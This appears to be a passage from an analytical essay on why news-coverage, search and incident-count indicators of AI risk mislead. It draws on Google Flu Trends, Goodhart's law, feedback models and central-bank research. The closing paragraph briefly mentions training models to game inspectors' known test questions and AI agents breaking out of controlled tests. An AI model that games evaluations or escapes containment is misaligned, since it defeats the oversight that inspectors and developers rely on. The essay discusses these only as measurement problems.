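Google then changed the model to give less weight to searches made during heavy news coverage. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) report in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that in the next season the model's estimates were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and its peak was about 30% above the official one. They called the evidence that news coverage had caused the famous error "tenuous". Google's chart of news coverage seemed to start only in 2010, which left out both earlier panics. The estimate was also about 65% too high in the first week of 2012, a year before that error, but few people noticed because there was little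 flu that winter.

The CDC's figures, published two weeks later, showed when Google Flu Trends was wrong. Searches for "AI risk" have no equivalent check. If news coverage or a change in Google's search suggestions doubled those searches, the chart would look the same as if twice as many people had become worried.

### Groups that aim at the number

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart spoke at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference about central banks that set targets for the money supply. He said that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (repeated in Goodhart 2006). He described it as a throwaway remark, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, but it is now known as Goodhart's law.

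The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar law by studying the evaluation of social programmes. The more people use a number to make decisions, he wrote in 1976, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. *Campbell's Law* gives his example of a police force whose superiors judge it by the share of crimes it solves. Officers put off recording complaints until they have solved them, which distorts the statistic. They also offer suspects plea bargains in return for confessing to crimes they did not commit, which distorts the statistic and makes the policing itself worse.

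Article counts are probably the easiest AI attention indicator to raise deliberately. Suppose journalists write 100 articles a month about AI and fraud and 100 about AI and jobs, and a regulator ranks risks by the number of articles. A company that sells fraud-detection software issues a press release, and 40 small websites reprint it. Fraud now leads by 140 to 100, although journalists' views of the two risks haven't changed.

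Press releases are common enough for this to matter, as CSET's count of the competition frame showed. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collected 921,057 links to online articles that mentioned AI, then kept only those from a curated list of news outlets, to exclude press releases and sites that merely collect other outlets' stories. That left 178,172 links, or 19%. The filter also removes real newspapers missing from the list, so not all of the excluded links were press releases, but a count without the filter would measure something very different from news coverage.

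Organised campaigns, such as election advertising and safety videos, are harder to classify. If a campaign leads a million people to read about AI risk, attention really has risen, and an index ought to show it, but the rise is not evidence that AI has become more dangerous. An index is misleading when a campaign creates only the appearance of interest, for instance with automated accounts. Lazer and colleagues noted that political campaigns and companies, knowing that journalists watched Twitter, had used many tactics to make their candidate or product trend there.

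There is no clear case yet of anyone trying to manipulate an index of AI risk, probably because little depends on one. Incident counts may be the first to be manipulated. If officials or customers start to rank AI companies by the incident reports that the US government now demands, each company will have a reason to define an incident narrowly, while its critics can send borderline cases to the AI Incident Database. Campbell similarly thought that if surveys decided what happened to local services, political organisations would campaign for particular answers as they campaign for votes.

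### When an effective response hides the harm

An indicator can also fail when everybody is honest and nobody is confused by the news. Let θ be the harm that AI would do if nobody responded, H the harm that remains after the government has responded, and I an index of reported harm. The index is imperfect, so it equals the remaining harm plus noise n, such as a slow news month or an editor's sudden interest in AI:

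I = H + n.

The government watches the index and reduces harm in proportion to it, with a strength k:

H = θ − kI.

Putting the second equation into the first gives I = θ − kI + n, so

I = (θ + n)/(1 + k).

Substituting this back gives H = (θ − kn)/(1 + k), which is the formula for settled attention in the earlier feedback model with g = −k. All these quantities are differences from their usual level, so a negative value means less than usual.

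For example, suppose θ is 2, n is 0.5 and k is 1. The index is then 1.25, so the government removes 1.25 of harm and 0.75 remains. Adding the noise of 0.5 to the remaining harm gives 1.25, which matches the index.

To see how well the index tracks harm over many months, suppose that θ varies with a variance of 1 and the noise, unrelated to it, with a variance of 0.25. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) The correlation between the index and the remaining harm is then

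(1 − 0.25k) / √(1.25 × (1 + 0.25k²)),

and the variance of the remaining harm is (1 + 0.25k²)/(1 + k)².

| Strength of response k | Correlation of index with remaining harm | Variance of remaining harm | Correlation of index with θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 8 | −0.22 | 0.21 | 0.89 |

At k = 4, the harm that people still suffer varies least, and the index has no correlation with it. A researcher who compared the two would conclude that the index was worthless and might advise the government to drop it. If the government did, the variance of harm would rise from 0.20 back to 1.

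The zero and the minimum fall at the same k because the government makes the best use of the index only when the index no longer tends to rise or fall with remaining harm. If the index still tended to be high when remaining harm was high, the government could do better by reacting to it more strongly. If the index tended to be high when remaining harm was low, as at k = 8, the government would be overreacting to noise.

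The last column of the table does not change, because a response shrinks the index without altering what moves it. The index still tracks the danger that would exist without a response as well as before, but a reader has to know k to interpret it. If the index is 0.5, θ + n is 0.5 when nobody is responding and 2.5 when k is 4.

The model assumes that the government adjusts smoothly until its response and the reading are consistent with each other. If it instead responded in full to last month's reading, a strong response would overshoot. With k at 4 and θ + n steady at 1, a first reading of 1 would lead the government to remove 4 units of harm. The next reading would be −3, and the swings would keep growing.

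For most kinds of AI harm, k is probably still small. Congress has passed no general AI law, so a weak link between an AI index and actual harm is more likely to come from a bad index than from government action that reduced the harm. Software security may be an exception, since companies that read about a flaw can repair it within days.

### Central banks and share prices

The same problem arises in monetary policy. In the late 1980s, some US Federal Reserve officials wanted to set policy by watching commodity prices and other indicators that had predicted inflation, and researchers judged these proposals by testing how well each indicator forecast it. The economist Michael Woodford pointed out in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy* (1994) that an indicator could fail this test because the central bank was already using it well. In his simplest model, inflation equals an indicator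 plus the effect of policy plus an unpredictable remainder. If the bank always sets policy to cancel the indicator, only the remainder is left, so the indicator appears to predict nothing.

Researchers could then at least advise the bank to carry on as before. Woodford thought this advice was of little use, because the Fed might not know what "as before" meant. He asked whether a new board member would have to adopt the opinions of the person they replaced.

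His second example concerns a central bank that relies on an outsider's published forecast. Suppose underlying pressure would produce 6% inflation, which the forecaster can see and the bank cannot. If the bank lowers inflation by one point for every point forecast, the correct forecast is 3%, since the bank removes three points and three remain. The bank learns that the forecast is only half the underlying pressure, so it starts removing two points for every point forecast, and the correct forecast falls to 2%. When the bank moves to three points, the correct forecast falls to 1.5%, and so on. For any fixed response the forecaster can find a forecast that comes true, but the bank always has a reason to change its response. A government that relied on one respected forecaster of AI catastrophe would have the same problem, and would end up reacting enormously to tiny changes in the forecast.

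Woodford advised central banks to prefer indicators of the causes of inflation to indicators of what people expect. Expectations already include a guess about what the central bank will do, so they change whenever the bank changes its policy. They can also be self-fulfilling. In one of his models, if the bank responds too strongly to a gap between interest rates, inflation can arise merely because people expect it. By this standard, most attention indicators are the wrong sort, because they record what people think about AI, including what they think governments will do. If a government spent more on AI whenever more articles appeared about a race with China, it could cause the race that the articles described.

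Economists have studied a similar problem with share prices. Knowledge at Wharton quotes Itay Goldstein's example of regulators who will rescue Citibank only if its share price is very low. Investors who expect a rescue may bid the price up, and the regulators lose the signal they were waiting for. *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, by Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, concluded that prices can become less revealing when people use them to decide whether to intervene.

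In the index model, the index still tracks the underlying danger as well as before, whatever the response. *Government intervention and information aggregation by prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2011) shows how that can also fail. In its model, investors have private information about a bank but trade on it cautiously because they might be wrong. A government that rescues weak banks partly using its own information protects these investors, since it tends to step in when the bank turns out worse than the price suggested. They then trade more boldly, so the price reflects more of what they know. If the government relies on the price instead, the investors lose this protection and trade less, so the price contains less information for the government to use.

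A government should therefore commit in advance to relying on prices somewhat less than it will later be tempted to. Bond and Goldstein suggest, perhaps only half seriously, that an official who is overconfident about the government's own information would achieve this. Information the government gathers itself is also worth more than it seems, because it makes prices more informative as well as improving the decision. The results reverse when the government amplifies what is happening, for example by closing weak banks, because relying on prices then makes them more informative.

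A betting market on AI disasters would face the same difficulty. If officials promised to inspect AI companies whenever the market's estimate of the chance of a serious accident rose above 20%, traders who found evidence of danger would expect an inspection to reduce that danger. They would then have less to gain from betting on an accident, and less reason to look for evidence.

### Re-estimating every year

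Analysts usually deal with a changing relationship by estimating it again. In the 2020 paper that introduced the term "performative prediction", Juan Perdomo and three colleagues studied when this works. They call a prediction rule stable if it is still the best rule for the data that result from people using it. Analysts who re-estimate a stable rule on those data get the same rule. Similarly, a forecast can come true after people react to it if the forecaster publishes the right figure.

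In the index model, analysts estimate how much remaining harm is associated with each extra point on the index. The estimate is 0.8 − 0.2k, where k is the strength of the government's response. Suppose the government sets k at five times the latest estimate. Before it acts, the estimate is 0.8, so it sets k at 4. The response works, so the next estimate is zero and the government stops. The estimate then returns to 0.8 and the government starts again. It alternates between k = 4 and no response for as long as analysts keep updating the estimate.

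A more cautious government that responds at 2.5 times the estimate appears to do better. Its k goes from 2 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.25, and settles at about 1.33. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that re-estimating leads to a stable rule if the rule affects the data weakly enough.

At a stable point, analysts have no reason to change their estimate, but the estimate may still lead to bad policy. The cautious government ends up with a variance of harm of about 0.27, when it could have had 0.20. Its analysts would see nothing wrong, since each year's data would match the previous year's figure. A stable rule may also be less accurate than another rule that leads people to behave more predictably. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the stable rule and the most accurate rule are close when reactions are weak. An accurate prediction can also cause harm, as in the earlier example of the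 60% forecast.

### News coverage as a guide to AI risk

These problems would matter in practice if officials used press coverage to decide which AI risks to deal with first. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos propose something close to this in two papers from 2025. They argue that experts at AI companies, mostly in rich countries, tend to miss harms outside their own experience, and that journalists have uncovered serious ones, such as the Dutch scandal in which an algorithm helped to wrongly accuse parents of child-benefit fraud. They recommend using news coverage to supplement expert assessment, not replace it.

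*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* uses English-language articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers could download only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles that passed their filter, mainly because of paywalls and dead links. A language model found 12,385 articles that described harm from AI and sorted the harms into seven categories. It did this well on a sample that the researchers had labelled by hand.

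Which risks get the most coverage depends on the country. In South Africa, 44.6% of the articles covered social, economic and environmental harms, and 32.5% covered malicious use, such as disinformation and cyberattacks. In Britain, malicious use came first at 38.0%, followed by social, economic and environmental harms at 36.8%. An assessor who ranked risks by coverage would set different priorities in the two countries. Those priorities might be right if the harms differ, or they might only reflect what British and South African editors find interesting.

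Differences between left-leaning and right-leaning US outlets are hard to interpret because the same category can contain opposite complaints. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9% from left-leaning ones. The right-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots biased against conservatives and Google's Gemini showing America's founders as people of colour. The left-leaning ones wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. A developer who saw only that "discrimination" was rising would not know what to fix, and addressing one complaint might lead to more of the other.

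In the category for unsafe or failing AI systems, there was a similar split, with right-leaning outlets tending to write about AI that could destroy humanity and left-leaning ones about chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, the researchers' earlier preprint, covers 27 countries and counts existential risks separately. These risks appeared in 7.24% of all articles, 9.1% of those from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. The preprint draws on the same news database and period, so it does not independently confirm the other paper. Its language model was also less reliable at sorting harms into categories.

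Allaham and colleagues ask assessors to allow for national and political differences, but they treat coverage as something assessors only observe. If ranking high in coverage brought a risk funding or regulation, campaigners and companies would have a much stronger reason to place stories about it. The ranking would also be hard to interpret after a few years of use. Harms from the way people interact with AI, such as over-reliance, received the least coverage, at about 9% of articles. In 2030, a similar figure could mean that the problem is small, that journalists cannot see it, or that somebody has dealt with it.

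News coverage is much safer to use as a source of leads than as a score. An assessor can check whether a reported wrongful arrest happened, and the answer does not depend on how many outlets repeated the story or why they did.

### Remedies and their costs

Combining several indicators is the most obvious remedy, and it worked for flu. Over the period that Lazer and colleagues tested, the average error was 0.486 for Google's estimates, 0.311 for a projection from old CDC figures and 0.232 for a combination of the two. In the index model, averaging three equally noisy indexes with unrelated errors would let the government reduce the variance of harm from 0.20 to about 0.08. But the errors in searches, article counts and incident databases are related, because all three rise when newspapers become interested in AI, so averaging them would leave much of that error in place. Polls are a better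 addition because they measure concern, which does not simply follow attention. Using more indicators can also backfire. In Bond and Goldstein's model, letting the government learn from several securities instead of one is not an easy solution and sometimes makes prices less informative overall.

Fixing the list of keywords in advance stops researchers from adjusting an index until it gives the result they expect, and makes one year comparable with the next, but the list slowly goes out of date. Publishing the list also shows people which words to use. Google kept its flu terms secret for this reason after the New York Times episode, but outsiders then could not find out why the estimates were wrong. Lazer and colleagues discovered, from an archived copy of Google's website, that a file labelled as results from the 2009 model held results from the 2008 one. A reasonable compromise would be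 to publish each list when researchers replace it, and to run the old and new lists side by side for a year. For flu, Santillana and colleagues (2014) replaced the fixed list with a method that picks search terms automatically and updates the model every week as new CDC figures arrive. That method needs a trustworthy official series to update against, which AI risk does not have.

Researchers can estimate how strongly people respond to an index from events that raise attention without changing the danger. If an essay containing no new facts would have raised the index by 1 without a reaction, but the index rises by only 0.2, then 1/(1 + k) is 0.2. The strength of the response, k, is therefore 4. Such events are rare, though, and even the Citrini essay was not a clean test. Researchers would also have to guess how far the index would have risen if nobody had reacted.

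An easier option is to keep a record of how people respond to the index. If the index is at 0.5 and the government has removed 2 units of harm, the index would have been at 2.5 had nobody acted. For AI, the record would be a dated list of laws, inspections, product delays and repairs, with an estimate of what each achieved. These effects are hard to estimate because there is no common unit for a delayed model and a new auditing rule, and companies often repair things without telling anyone. Publishing the record could also have side effects. In Bond and Goldstein's model, a government that wants to correct problems makes prices more informative by announcing its goals. It makes them less informative by revealing what it knows about a company, because investors then have less to gain from their own information.

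Measuring harm directly avoids most of these problems. Three-week-old CDC figures gave a better picture of current flu levels than Google's instant estimates. For AI, people could check 1,000 random decisions by a loan-approval system. If 30 turn out to be wrongful refusals, then about 3% of the system's decisions are wrongful refusals, regardless of press coverage. Safety tests of new models and inspections inside companies serve the same purpose for harms that have not yet happened.

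Direct measurement is slow and expensive, and it depends on access that companies can refuse. Companies can also game a test as easily as campaigners can game an article count, by training a model to do well on the questions inspectors are known to ask. Inspectors can make that harder by changing the questions, but then they can't compare this year's score with last year's. For the worst outcome, human extinction, there will never be a harm rate to measure, so inspectors can count only warning signs, such as AI agents that break out of a controlled test. Companies can miss even those, as OpenAI did at first.
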